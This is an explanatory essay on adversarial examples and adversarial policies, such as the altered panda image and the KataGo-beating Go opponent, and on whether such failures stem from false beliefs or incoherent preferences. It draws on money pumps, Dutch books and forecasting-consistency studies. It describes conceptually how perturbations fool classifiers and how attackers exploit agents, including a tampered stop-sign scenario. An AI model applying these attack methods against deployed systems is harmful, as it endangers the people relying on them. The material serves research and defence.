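# Adversarial Examples and Exploited Agents: False Beliefs or Incoherent Preferences?

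## What is being asked when a system is fooled

Adversarial examples are inputs chosen by an attacker to make a machine-learning model err. The standard case is an image classifier, a program that labels pictures and gives a degree of confidence for each label. Programs that act, such as those that play board games, have a similar weakness. An opponent that trains against one program can find a strategy that beats it, even if the same strategy fails against everyone else. Researchers call such a strategy an adversarial policy and the program under attack the victim.

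In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made the best-known altered picture by adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. The pattern changed each pixel by no more than the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, and people cannot tell the two pictures apart. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), the classifier's answer went from "panda" with 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3%.

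The second case comes from the board game Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but the opponent lost to human amateurs.

When a system is fooled, it may have held a false belief, such as that a picture showed a gibbon or that a doomed group of Go stones was safe. Or its preferences may have been incoherent, so that it would have made choices leading to a loss even if it had been perfectly informed. The two faults call for different repairs. Better data or better perception may correct a false belief, but neither will help an agent whose preferences are circular.

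"Belief" and "preference" are words for people, so applying them to programs takes care. A system's world model is whatever in it determines what it treats as true and what it expects to follow. In a classifier, this may be just the weights that turn pixels into label scores, rather than a separate part. Preferences are rankings of outcomes. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) defines them by behaviour, so that an agent prefers A to B if it would choose A when it could have either. Utilities are numbers assigned to outcomes, with higher numbers for the outcomes the agent prefers. They exist only if the preferences fit into a single ranking.

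Decision theory joins belief and preference in one formula. Let Cr(s) be the agent's credence in a state of the world s, meaning its degree of belief expressed as a probability. Let U(s, a) be the utility of what happens in that state if the agent performs act a. The expected utility of the act is then a sum over all the states:

EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(s, a)

Bales gives the example of a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails. If utility equals money, the bet has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = 3, and an agent that maximises expected utility accepts it. An agent might refuse because it gives heads a credence of only 0.2, which makes the expected utility 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 4 = −1.2. Or it might have the odds right but mind losing £4 as much as it would enjoy winning £11, which makes the expected utility 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 11 = −0.5. An observer would see the same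 refusal in both cases, but only the first agent has a false belief. Neither has incoherent preferences, because an agent can strongly dislike losing without being inconsistent.

### How small changes add up in a classifier

An attacker who could change an image without limits could paste a gibbon over the panda, and the classifier would then be right to change its answer. Researchers therefore define a perturbation set, the changes that the attacker may make. One such set lets each pixel value change by at most 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file, or about 3% of the range. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that, contrary to a common misunderstanding, the change need not be invisible. That paper counts an output as a mistake if it differs from the label people gave the original image.

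Attackers can often also choose which mistake the system makes. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) shows a photograph of bananas that a standard network labels as a baseball, a power drill or a crocodile, depending on the perturbation. No perturbation changes any pixel value by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear classifier to explain how such small changes to the inputs can have such a large effect. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the products. It assigns one label if the total is positive and another if it is negative. If an attacker can change each input by at most ε, the best attack raises every input with a positive weight by ε and lowers every input with a negative weight by ε, so that all the changes move the total in the same direction. With n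 inputs and an average absolute weight of m, the total moves by ε × m × n.

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, three colour values per pixel, each scaled from 0 to 1. If the average absolute weight is 0.01 and each input can change by at most 8/255, a single input can move the score by only about 0.0003 on average, but all of them together can move it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function, a picture with a score of −0.40 has a 40% probability of the positive label. The attack raises the score to 0.56 and the probability to 64%, which flips the label.

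Random noise of the same strength would hardly matter. If each input moved up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the changes would cancel out. With every weight at 0.01 in size, the typical shift would be about 0.017, roughly 55 times smaller than the attacker's. A classifier can therefore cope well with grainy photographs and still fail against someone who knows its weights. An attacker can cause a larger shift in larger pictures, because the limit on each value stays the same while the number of values grows. At the same average weight, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels would allow a shift of about 47, although a classifier with more inputs may well have smaller weights.

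Goodfellow and colleagues also tried the attack on a linear model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misread 1.6% of ordinary digits, but 99% when they let each pixel value change by 0.25. People can easily read digits with changes of that size.

It is less certain whether deep networks fail for the same reason. Goodfellow and colleagues believed that they do, because engineers build them to behave almost linearly so that they are easy to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption of near-linearity and found that it did not hold. The original picture and its altered version lay on different linear pieces of the network, and the network bent more along the direction of the attack than along a random direction. The arithmetic proves that this kind of failure needs no exotic cause, but not that every failure has the same cause. A rival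 explanation attributes the failures to non-robust features, which are patterns that do predict the label but that a small allowed change can reverse.

In the linear example, the score is an estimate of what the picture shows, and the attack makes that estimate wrong. The example doesn't involve preferences.

### A preference that runs in a circle

Incoherent preferences lead to a different kind of loss. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No utilities can represent these preferences, since they would require U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A). Suppose the agent will pay a fee of 1 to swap what it holds for something it prefers. It starts with A, and a trader makes three offers.

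| Swap | Gives up | Receives | Why it accepts | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | prefers C to A | 1 |
| 2 | C | B | prefers B to C | 2 |
| 3 | B | A | prefers A to B | 3 |

The agent holds A again and is 3 poorer, and the trader can start over. This is a money pump. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, illustrates it with pizza toppings and a single penny. In Gustafsson's (2022) *Money-Pump Arguments*, a university dean sells a new professor three contracts in turn for $20 each, and the last is the one the professor started with.

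Nobody deceives the agent about A, B or C, and it gets what it paid for at every swap. But the argument assumes that the agent treats each offer as the last, which the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* considers a serious flaw. An agent that knows the whole plan can reason backwards from the end. It would swap B for A at the third offer, so accepting the second would leave it with A, and it prefers the C it would already hold. It therefore accepts the first offer, declines the second and keeps C. The pump fails because the agent has paid only once, for something it prefers to A.

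Gustafsson repairs the argument by changing the order of the offers. The agent again begins with A. First it can pay the fee to keep A, which ends the offers. If it refuses, it can take B, which also ends them. If it refuses again, it can take C or keep A for nothing. At the last step it would take C, since it prefers C to A. The second step is therefore a choice between B and C, and it would take B. That makes the first step a choice between B and A minus the fee. Since the agent prefers A to B by more than the fee, it pays, even though it could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer.

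This time the agent knew everything in advance and lost anyway, so the fault lies in the structure of its preferences. Gustafsson requires full knowledge because losing to someone who knows more than you do need not be a sign of irrationality. *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* uses the same condition, with an imagined exploiter who is a clever bookie but knows no more than the agent. The condition also applies to Dutch books, which are sets of bets that an agent accepts by its own probabilities and that together lose money whatever happens. An agent that gives heads 60% and tails 70% on the same toss is open to a Dutch book. An agent that gives heads 90% and tails 10% on a fair coin may lose a lot of money, but it is not open to a Dutch book, because its probabilities are consistent even though they are wrong.

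Current language models seem to have few circular preferences. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had models choose between assets that differed in expected return and risk, and found that the models' rankings were transitive or very nearly so. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single utility ranking to the pairwise choices of each of seven models in four subject areas. On average, the rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting.

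Presentation is the weaker point. Buchanan and Foster found that the value a model attached to an option could change when the option moved to another place in the menu, or with how a third, plainly inferior asset was presented beside the other two. The order of preference stayed fairly stable, changing only where a model was close to indifferent. A trader who controlled the layout of every menu might still profit from this, though probably not much per trade. Both experiments also concern choices between options on a page, which are quite different from a series of trades with real resources at stake.

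### What "exploitable" means in a game

Game theorists use "exploitable" for a different property. Wang and colleagues define an agent's exploitability as the expected utility a best-responding opponent achieves against it beyond the game's minimax value, which is what the opponent could secure against perfect play.

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a win can be scored as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The value of the game is then 0, because a player who picks all three throws equally often averages 0 against any opponent. If a player instead throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always throws paper wins half the games, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25. No other reply does better, so the player's exploitability is 0.25.

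This player's preferences need not be faulty. It prefers winning to drawing and drawing to losing, and no money pump can exploit that ranking. Its error is in what it believes about its opponent. If it expects opponents to throw at random, favoring rock is not a mistake given that belief, because every throw then has an expected score of 0.

In rock-paper-scissors, a few sums give the exact rate at which the best possible opponent, called a best response, beats a given strategy. Go has around 10^172 possible states, so nobody can compute a best response. An adversarial policy's win rate gives a lower bound instead, because the best possible opponent wins at least as often.

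Wang and colleagues describe their result as "non-transitivity", which could be confused with intransitive preferences. Their adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats strong humans, and human amateurs beat the adversary. This is a cycle in the results of games between players, whereas a money pump exploits a cycle in one agent's ranking of outcomes. A cycle of wins, like the one in rock-paper-scissors, implies nothing about any player's preferences.

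### From avoiding exploitation to maximising expected utility

The difference affects more than the choice of repair, because a well-known argument about advanced AI depends on the word "exploitable". Its early source is Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, and the best-known version is Yudkowsky's. The conclusion is that very capable systems will behave as if they maximise expected utility, whatever goes on inside them. If so, people could predict something about such systems before anyone has built one. Bales sets the argument out roughly as follows.

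1. An agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms behaves as if it maximises expected utility. This much is a mathematical theorem.
2. An agent that violates any of the axioms will accept some series of trades that leaves it with a guaranteed loss.
3. Highly capable AI systems will not be open to such trades, because developers and competition will have weeded out so costly a weakness.
4. Highly capable AI systems will therefore satisfy the axioms and behave as if they maximise expected utility.

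The axioms concern prospects, which are outcomes with probabilities attached. Under completeness, given any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out circles like the one above, among other things. Under continuity, an agent that ranks A over B over C will give up a certain B for a gamble between A and C if A is likely enough, and will keep B if C is likely enough. Under independence, an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and some third prospect to a gamble between B and that same prospect at the same odds.

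The second step is hard to defend for continuity. Bales notes that no one has found a money pump for continuity, and that the closest argument is weaker. An agent that will accept no risk of C, however small, will pay a penny to remove a 10% chance of C, and the same penny to remove a one-in-a-billion chance. The agent's loss is not guaranteed, because it gets a lower risk of C for its penny, though the payment may look foolish.

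Elliott Thornley, another philosopher, attacks the same step by questioning completeness, the assumption that an agent's preferences have no gaps. An agent with a gap might prefer neither a Fabergé egg to a lost wedding album nor the album to the egg, even if a dollar were added to either. Such an agent might swap the egg for the album and later the album for the egg minus a dollar, leaving it a dollar worse off. But nothing in its preferences forces it to make both swaps. It can follow a policy of never taking anything it ranks below an option it has already turned down, which prevents the loss without making it act against a preference. Thornley concludes that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid such losses. Bales, however, suspects that the money pump argument for completeness does work when the aim is only to model how an AI system behaves.

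Bales also disputes the third step. Company boards face ruthless competition and still decide by majority vote, a procedure that can produce circular preferences even when every member's own ranking is consistent. A weakness does no harm if no one is in a position to exploit it, and removing it takes effort that developers could spend on improving the system in other ways. He would accept the weaker claim that the threat of exploitation pushes AI systems some way towards expected-utility maximisation, especially where exploitation is likely.

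He also doubts that the conclusion would be of much use if it were true. Someone who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot and a third to get the apple back seems to have been money-pumped, but may value a banana most at one o'clock, a carrot most at two and an apple most at three. With enough freedom in choosing the utilities, an observer can describe any behaviour as maximising expected utility, so predicting that a system will maximise it rules nothing out. Bales would make the prediction informative by limiting which utilities an observer may attribute to the system, but this requires independent knowledge of which preferences such systems are likely to have.

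All of this concerns money pumps, which Bales stresses are a narrow form of exploitation. Coherent preferences don't protect people from fraudsters who feed them false information, or from investors who profit by knowing the market better than they do. The altered panda looks like a case of false information. KataGo's defeat looks more like a trade with a better-informed investor, because Wang and colleagues let their adversary consult KataGo's network on any position, while KataGo kept a fixed strategy and had no comparable knowledge of its opponent. This violates the condition that, in a money pump, the exploiter must know no more than the agent.

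The two senses are easy to confuse. Omohundro counts a system as exploited if it loses resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. Read literally, this covers a Go program whose goal is to win and which is tricked into losing. But maximising expected utility doesn't prevent exploitation in this broad sense, because an agent can maximise perfectly on false beliefs and lose every time. Great skill doesn't guarantee safety either. KataGo was already far stronger than any human, yet *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new versions of the attack still worked after its developer had trained it on earlier ones. In the narrow sense, KataGo's losses are not evidence about the third step unless someone can show that its preferences caused them.

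A program might contain two parts that rank the same final positions differently, and a clever opponent might steer play back and forth between them, gaining a little each time. The program would then be exploitable in both senses. We could not tell this from a list of its lost games, because a program with consistent aims and a blind spot could have played the same losing moves.

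## How to tell a false belief from an inconsistent preference

Three tests can provide the evidence missing from a list of lost games. They are ordered from least to most access to the system required.

1. The information test: did the exploiter need to know something that the victim had wrong?
2. The correction test: if someone corrects the false belief and leaves the preferences alone, does the loss stop?
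3. The forecast test: did the victim's own forecast miss the loss?

A yes on any of the three tests is evidence of a false belief. Each test can mislead, so it helps to start with a case where all three give the same answer.

### A car that drives past a stop sign

Suppose a self-driving car uses a classifier to estimate the probability p that there is a stop sign ahead. Driving past a sign has a loss of 100, and braking when there is no sign has a loss of 1. The expected loss is then 100p for driving on and 1 − p for braking. The car brakes when 100p is larger than 1 − p, which happens when p is above 1/101 (just under 1%). An attacker now alters the picture of a real stop sign.

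| Picture | Estimated p | Expected cost of driving on | Expected cost of braking | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 98 | 0.02 | brakes |
| Altered | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.999 | drives on |

The attack changes the car's action but not the losses of 100 and 1, and the car applies the same rule both times. All three tests indicate a false belief. The attacker had information about the sign that the car lacked. With the right probability and the same losses, the car would have braked. Its expected loss from driving on was 0.1, but the actual loss was 100.

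The costs do affect how strong the attack has to be. If the classifier turns scores into probabilities with the logistic function, a probability of 0.98 corresponds to a score of about 3.9. The most likely label changes from "sign" to "no sign" when the score falls below 0, but the car keeps braking until it falls below about −4.6. To prevent braking, the attacker must therefore lower the score by about 8.5 rather than 3.9. An attack that brought the probability down to 0.02 would count as a success in a test of the classifier, but the car would still stop.

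Suppose a second car sees the sign correctly, but its designers entered the penalty for passing a stop sign as −100 instead of 100. The car counts passing the sign as a gain, so it drives on however likely it thinks a stop sign is. A bystander would see the same accident, but the answer to all three tests is now no. Nobody had to know more than the car did, better eyesight wouldn't help, and the car forecast exactly what happened. Its preferences are still coherent because they fit a single ranking, though a terrible one. Ruling out false beliefs is therefore not enough to show that an agent's preferences are incoherent. The agent must also lose something by its own ranking, and this car has lost nothing it values.

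### What the exploiter had to know

The information test requires that the bookmaker in a Dutch book may know no more than the agent. *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* adds that the bookmaker may know the odds the agent has announced. Mahtani, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, proposes a stricter standard, under which an agent is incoherent only if it would accept as fair a set of bets that loses under every interpretation of the claims involved. The bettor who gave heads 60% and tails 70% is incoherent by this standard too, because the bettor would lose money at those prices on any claim and its opposite. The attack on the car, by contrast, harms the car only if there really is a sign.

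An attacker's access to the victim's network is harder to classify. The network's outputs are like announced odds, which the bookmaker is allowed to know. But an attacker who can run the network in advance also learns how the victim will respond to pictures or positions it hasn't seen yet, and the victim doesn't know that.

The exploiter may also have no knowledge in the ordinary sense. An automated search can try thousands of random changes and keep those that work. Its information comes from the feedback, so the test has to cover the whole process that selects the offers. Similarly, a bookmaker who knows nothing has the same advantage as one who knows the results if a partner cancels every bet the bookmaker is about to lose.

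The test can also mislead in the other direction, because a well-informed exploiter may not be using its information. A dealer who knows more about gold than a customer could still exploit the customer's circular preferences with a money pump. One can check this by repeating the exchange with a dealer who knows no more than the customer. If the customer still loses, the extra knowledge was not the cause.

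A sure loss to a bookmaker who knows no more than you do does not necessarily show that you are incoherent. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs, 2009) discusses an example from David Christensen's *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991), in which an imaginary drug makes people 99% sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. Suppose you know that you will take the drug tonight. This afternoon you put the chance that you can fly at 0.1%, so 10 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if you can, and you sell the bookmaker one. Tonight, after taking the drug, you think $99 is a fair price and buy the ticket back. You have lost $98.90 whether or not you can fly, even though the bookmaker knew nothing that you didn't.

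Briggs calls this self-doubt. Your beliefs this afternoon are sensible, including the belief that you will soon hold a silly one. To tell self-doubt from incoherence, Briggs keeps the bets fixed and considers every way the world could be, including worlds where the agent's beliefs are different. Incoherent bets lose in all of them, but in the drug example you keep the 10 cents in worlds where you never take the drug and never buy the ticket back.

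Philosophers disagree about whether bets made at different times can reveal a faulty kind of inconsistency. As Briggs reports, Christensen held that they never do, because changing your mind is like disagreeing with another person. Briggs replies that nobody could plan or draw inferences without some coherence between earlier and later beliefs. *Diachronic Dutch Books* objects that Briggs's test still counts some cases of self-doubt as incoherence. The dispute matters for machines because many attacks on agents take place over several steps. A car that expects someone to tamper with its camera tomorrow is in much the same position as the person who expects to take the drug. A bookmaker could profit from the expected change in the car's estimates, but the error would be in what the car believes tomorrow.

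### Correcting the belief and nothing else

The correction test is stronger evidence than a description of the attack because it is an experiment. But the result means little if the correction also changes the preferences. Suppose the car's engineers respond to the accident by raising the penalty for passing a stop sign from 100 to 10,000. The car now brakes whenever p is above about 0.0001, so it brakes even for a one-in-5,000 chance of a sign. When it sees the altered picture again, it compares an expected penalty of 10 for driving on with 0.999 for braking, and it stops. The engineers have ended the loss by changing the preferences, although the belief is as wrong as before and the preferences were never at fault.

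Retraining the whole system has a similar drawback, since it can change the system's beliefs and goals at the same time. It is cleaner to leave the system unchanged and correct its input, for instance by giving the car the true probability from another source. This still assumes that the costs are fixed numbers. If the system learned them from examples, they are estimates too, and an attacker may be able to distort them.

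A correction can also give the agent too much information. An agent with circular preferences may escape a simple money pump if it is told every offer in advance, even though its preferences are still circular. The correction should therefore address only the agent's false beliefs about the options in front of it. A stronger version of the experiment uses Gustafsson's rearranged offers, which exploit even an agent that knows all the offers in advance.

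If the loss continues after the correction, a second false belief may be responsible. The car might see the stop sign clearly but overestimate its brakes on a wet road and start to slow down too late. Misreading the sign is a perceptual error, a false belief about the present, while misjudging the brakes leads to a forecast error, a false belief about what will happen next. An engineer who corrected only the perceptual error would still see the car slide through the junction, and might wrongly conclude that it doesn't mind doing so.

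### Comparing the forecast with the result

The forecast test needs a record of what the system predicted when it acted. One surprise proves little, because a car that correctly estimates a 0.001 probability of a stop sign will still miss a sign about once in every thousand such decisions. But if it gives that estimate for a hundred altered pictures and all of them show stop signs, bad luck is not a reasonable explanation.

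An agent that fails to foresee a loss may still have inconsistent preferences. For example, an agent with circular preferences won't foresee the loss if it treats every offer as its last. It wrongly expects no further offers, but its preferences make those offers attractive when they come.

A correct forecast also doesn't prove that the preferences are inconsistent. The person about to take the drug can foresee the whole loss, yet a false belief still causes it. Someone who buys insurance also expects to lose money on average, but accepts this to avoid a disaster.

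The result also depends on which forecast the test uses. A system may report one estimate but act on another, and a program may have no separate forecast at all. The test is most informative when changing the recorded forecast also changes the action, as it does in the car.

### Why a record of trades cannot decide

Suppose a trader values gold at 10, silver at 6 and copper at 3. It holds silver, and a dealer offers to swap the silver for a copper bar painted to look like gold, charging a fee of 1. The trader accepts, then scratches the bar, sees the copper and pays another 1 to get its silver back.

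| Trade | Gives up | Expects | Receives | Expected gain after the fee | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | silver | gold | copper | 10 − 6 − 1 = 3 | 3 − 6 − 1 = −4 |
| 2 | copper | silver | silver | 6 − 3 − 1 = 2 | 6 − 3 − 1 = 2 |

The trader ends each round where it started, 2 poorer. It has one consistent ranking, and its only mistake was about the paint. But a record of only the metals and the fees would show it paying to exchange silver for copper and then copper for silver, which looks like a circular preference.

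A second trader might have perfect eyesight but always want whichever metal it isn't holding, and it would leave exactly the same record. A third might want different metals at different times of day, as in Bales's fruit example.

Labelling the bars correctly would distinguish the first two traders. The first would refuse to give up silver for a bar marked "copper", so the loop would never start. The second would keep paying, as would someone with circular preferences among all three metals. If the trader's expectations are on record, the forecast test also shows which trade went wrong. The first trader's first swap turned out 7 worse than expected, while its second swap turned out as expected.

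We can infer from an endless loop that a trader's preferences are inconsistent only if the trader can learn, because learning would eventually correct a false belief. If p is the trader's probability that a gold-looking bar is gold, and it doesn't count on getting its silver back, the swap is worth making when 10p + 3(1 − p) − 1 is more than 6, which requires p to be above 4/7, or about 57%. Suppose the trader has seen nine gold-looking bars, all genuine, and uses the share of genuine bars so far as its probability. It would accept seven fakes in a row, losing 14 in total, and then refuse the eighth because its probability would have fallen to 9/16, which is below 4/7. But attackers usually train against a fixed victim, which can repeat the same mistake forever even if its preferences are consistent.

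*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a much more general result about agents described as a reward function, which is what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The same trades could come from an agent that wants exactly what it does and plans perfectly, one that wants the opposite and always picks the worst action, or one that wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. Observing the agent for longer, even in new environments, doesn't show which explanation is right. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because these three explanations are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to make assumptions about what counts as reasonable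 behaviour.

The honest-labels experiment assumes that the trader is trying, with some competence, to get what it values. This assumption is often easier to justify for machines than for people, because someone wrote down the training goal. If we know an agent's utility, we may be able to infer a good deal about its beliefs from its behaviour. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that keep doing well when someone intervenes on different parts of their environment. The responses of such an agent determine an approximate causal model of everything in the environment that matters to its utility. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a procedure for recovering a world model from an agent's policy, without assuming that the agent acts optimally on its own beliefs.

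Those results require behaviour from a wide range of situations. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives an example where the range is too narrow. A medical AI chooses between two treatments. Its goal is known, and it has an accurate picture of how each treatment works on ordinary patients. Two world models fit all of this behaviour equally well but disagree about patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. In one model, the first treatment succeeds for 20% of these patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the first succeeds for 80% and the second for 40%. Nobody could therefore tell from the AI's past choices which treatment it would choose for these patients.

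### Probabilities that contradict one another

So far, a "no" on the information test has pointed to a fault in the preferences. But inconsistent beliefs can also be exploited without special knowledge. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) give the example of an AI that puts the Democrats' and the Republicans' chances of winning a presidential election at 60% each. The AI should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the Democrats win, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the Republicans win. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, making a profit without having to predict the winner.

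The AI's preference for more money over less is consistent. As with the coin, its probabilities only have to be consistent with each other to end the sure loss. The correction test for this fault should therefore replace the contradictory probabilities with consistent ones rather than true ones.

*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates how much a forecaster can lose this way over time. Let D be the largest gap between the probability a model gives any event now and the average probability it will give that event after its next piece of evidence. If the model can't bet more than it has, the largest sure loss is D/(1 + D) of its starting wealth. A gap of 0.25 would cost it up to 20%. The paper stresses that neither prediction need be inaccurate.

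Researchers have found this fault in language models. Paleka and colleagues ran ten kinds of logical check on models from 2024, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. More consistent models tended to forecast better, although some checks predicted accuracy far better than others. The researchers then built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to related questions until they were consistent. It improved on the checks it was built to pass, but not on other checks, and its forecasts became no more accurate. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) computed the largest profit a bookmaker could guarantee by betting against models' forecasts of stock returns. It found substantial incoherence, and adding irrelevant details to the questions could make it ten times worse.

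A single contradiction is weak evidence, because forecasts vary a little from one run to the next. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats a Dutch book as yes-or-no, since a bookmaker can increase any sure profit without limit by raising the stakes. Paleka and colleagues instead set a threshold, equivalent to giving the two parties a combined probability of 110%. The threshold is more useful for finding the cause of a real loss, because it leaves out contradictions too small to explain much.

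Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that the problem is built into any program that answers by predicting the next word. Suppose A and B cannot both be true, and the program divides its confidence among three hypotheses about how likely each is.

| | Confidence | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
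| Hypothesis 3 | 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most likely answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Each hypothesis is consistent, and so is their weighted average, which a rational bettor would use. But a program that always gives the most likely answer will put A at 30%, B at 40% and "A or B" at 30%. If tickets pay $100, it will buy A for $30, buy B for $40 and sell "A or B" for $30. The payouts cancel in every case, so it loses $40.

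The same mechanism can produce a money pump. Suppose the program assigns 40% confidence to the ranking A, B, C, and 20% each to B, C, A, to C, A, B and to C, B, A. When someone asks it to compare two options at a time, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 60% to 40%. Majority voting on a company board can produce the same cycle. Each ranking is consistent, so the fault is in the rule that turns the program's confidence into answers. Better information about A, B and C would not necessarily remove that fault, and neither would a new ranking.

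Goldstein's general argument for contradictory probabilities assumes that the program gives each hypothesis less than half of its confidence, and that its confidence in sentences fits what they mean. The argument mainly applies when each question comes in a separate conversation, since within one conversation the program can take its earlier answers into account. Buchanan and Foster's finding that models rarely rank options in a circle suggests that the conditions for the money pump are rare in practice, at least for simple choices between assets.

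*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) finds another source of contradiction, one that would remain even if training worked perfectly. Suppose that in the training text, people who write in one style affirm a certain claim 60% of the time, and people who write in another affirm it 40% of the time. A perfect predictor will give the claim a probability of 60% when asked in the first style and 40% when asked in the second. A bookmaker can then sell the predictor a $1 bet on the claim for 60 cents, buy the same bet back for 40 cents and keep the difference whether or not the claim is true. The predictor's probabilities are correct for the training text, where style was evidence about the writer, but they don't apply here because the bookmaker chose both styles freely. The contradiction comes from a mistaken assumption about where the question came from, and correcting that assumption would remove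 it.

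## Image classifiers: testing what the model responds to

An attack that fools an image classifier gives it a false belief about what the picture shows, but that belief can have different causes. Suppose a small perturbation makes a classifier label a photograph of a cat as "deer". The perturbation may exploit a quirk of that one network that has nothing to do with deer, a mistake that better training might remove. Or it may add a faint pattern that does tend to appear with deer in ordinary photographs. In that case, the network has drawn a reasonable conclusion from forged evidence, like the text predictor that took a freely chosen writing style as evidence about the writer.

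Researchers can tell the two apart by training a second network on the perturbed pictures and checking whether what it learns helps it classify ordinary photographs. Looking at the perturbation isn't enough, because it resembles noise in both cases.

### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) devised this test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Their classifier has two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns a picture x into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. They scale every feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. E is the average over all pictures and their labels, and Δ(x) is the perturbation set for x.

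- A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if E[y × f(x)] ≥ ρ. Its sign then tends to match the label.
- A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above 0, if E[min over δ in Δ(x) of y × f(x + δ)] ≥ γ. It still tends to match the label after the worst allowed change to every picture.
- A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above 0, but isn't γ-robustly useful for any γ of 0 or more.

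For example, suppose feature A is always +1 or −1 and matches the label on 90% of pictures. Its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the worst allowed perturbation moves it by 0.5, the average falls to 0.3, so A is robust. Feature B matches the label on 95% of pictures, so its usefulness is 0.9, but a perturbation can move it by 2. Its average under attack is then −1.1, so it indicates the wrong label.

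B is the better evidence as long as nobody attacks the classifier. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy on ordinary pictures, so it gives B at least as much weight as A. Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other pattern that predicts equally well.

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) points out that one can meet the definition by adding a useless, easily changed pattern to a useful, robust feature. The sum is useful because of the feature and non-robust because of the pattern, so an attack can change it without touching any real evidence. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) calls the definition vacuous, because every dataset has non-robust features in this sense. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such combinations but argue that their experiments rule them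 out, so their case depends on those experiments.

### Taking the non-robust features out of the data

The experiments mostly use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, deer and ships. The first experiment also needs adversarial training, which means training a network on worst-case perturbed pictures that are recomputed as the network changes. Ilyas and colleagues built a "robustified" training set as follows.

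1. Train a network adversarially, so that it relies mainly on robust features.
2. Give it a training picture, say of a cat, and record the activations in its second-to-last layer. These are the numbers from which the last layer computes the label.
3. Pick another training picture at random, whatever its class, and adjust its pixels until it produces nearly the same activations.
4. Label the result "cat" and put it in the new training set.

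Any pattern that the adversarially trained network doesn't respond to still comes from the randomly chosen picture, so it has no connection with the label "cat". Only the robust features should remain useful. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a network on this set in the ordinary way. It resisted attacks on the original test pictures, although its training had included no attacks. As a control, they built another set using an ordinary network in step 1. Training on that set gave good standard accuracy (the share of unaltered pictures classified correctly) but almost no robustness.

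Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. The last two columns give robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly under attack, for two limits on the change to each pixel value.

| Training | Unaltered pictures | Changes up to 3/255 | Changes up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set, ordinary training | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
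| Original set, adversarial training | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
| Robustified set, ordinary training | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Control set, ordinary training | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

Changing only the training data raised robust accuracy against weak attacks from 3.7% to 42.2%. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original team concludes that no part of the standard training recipe can fully explain the weakness, because the same recipe produces a more robust network when the data change.

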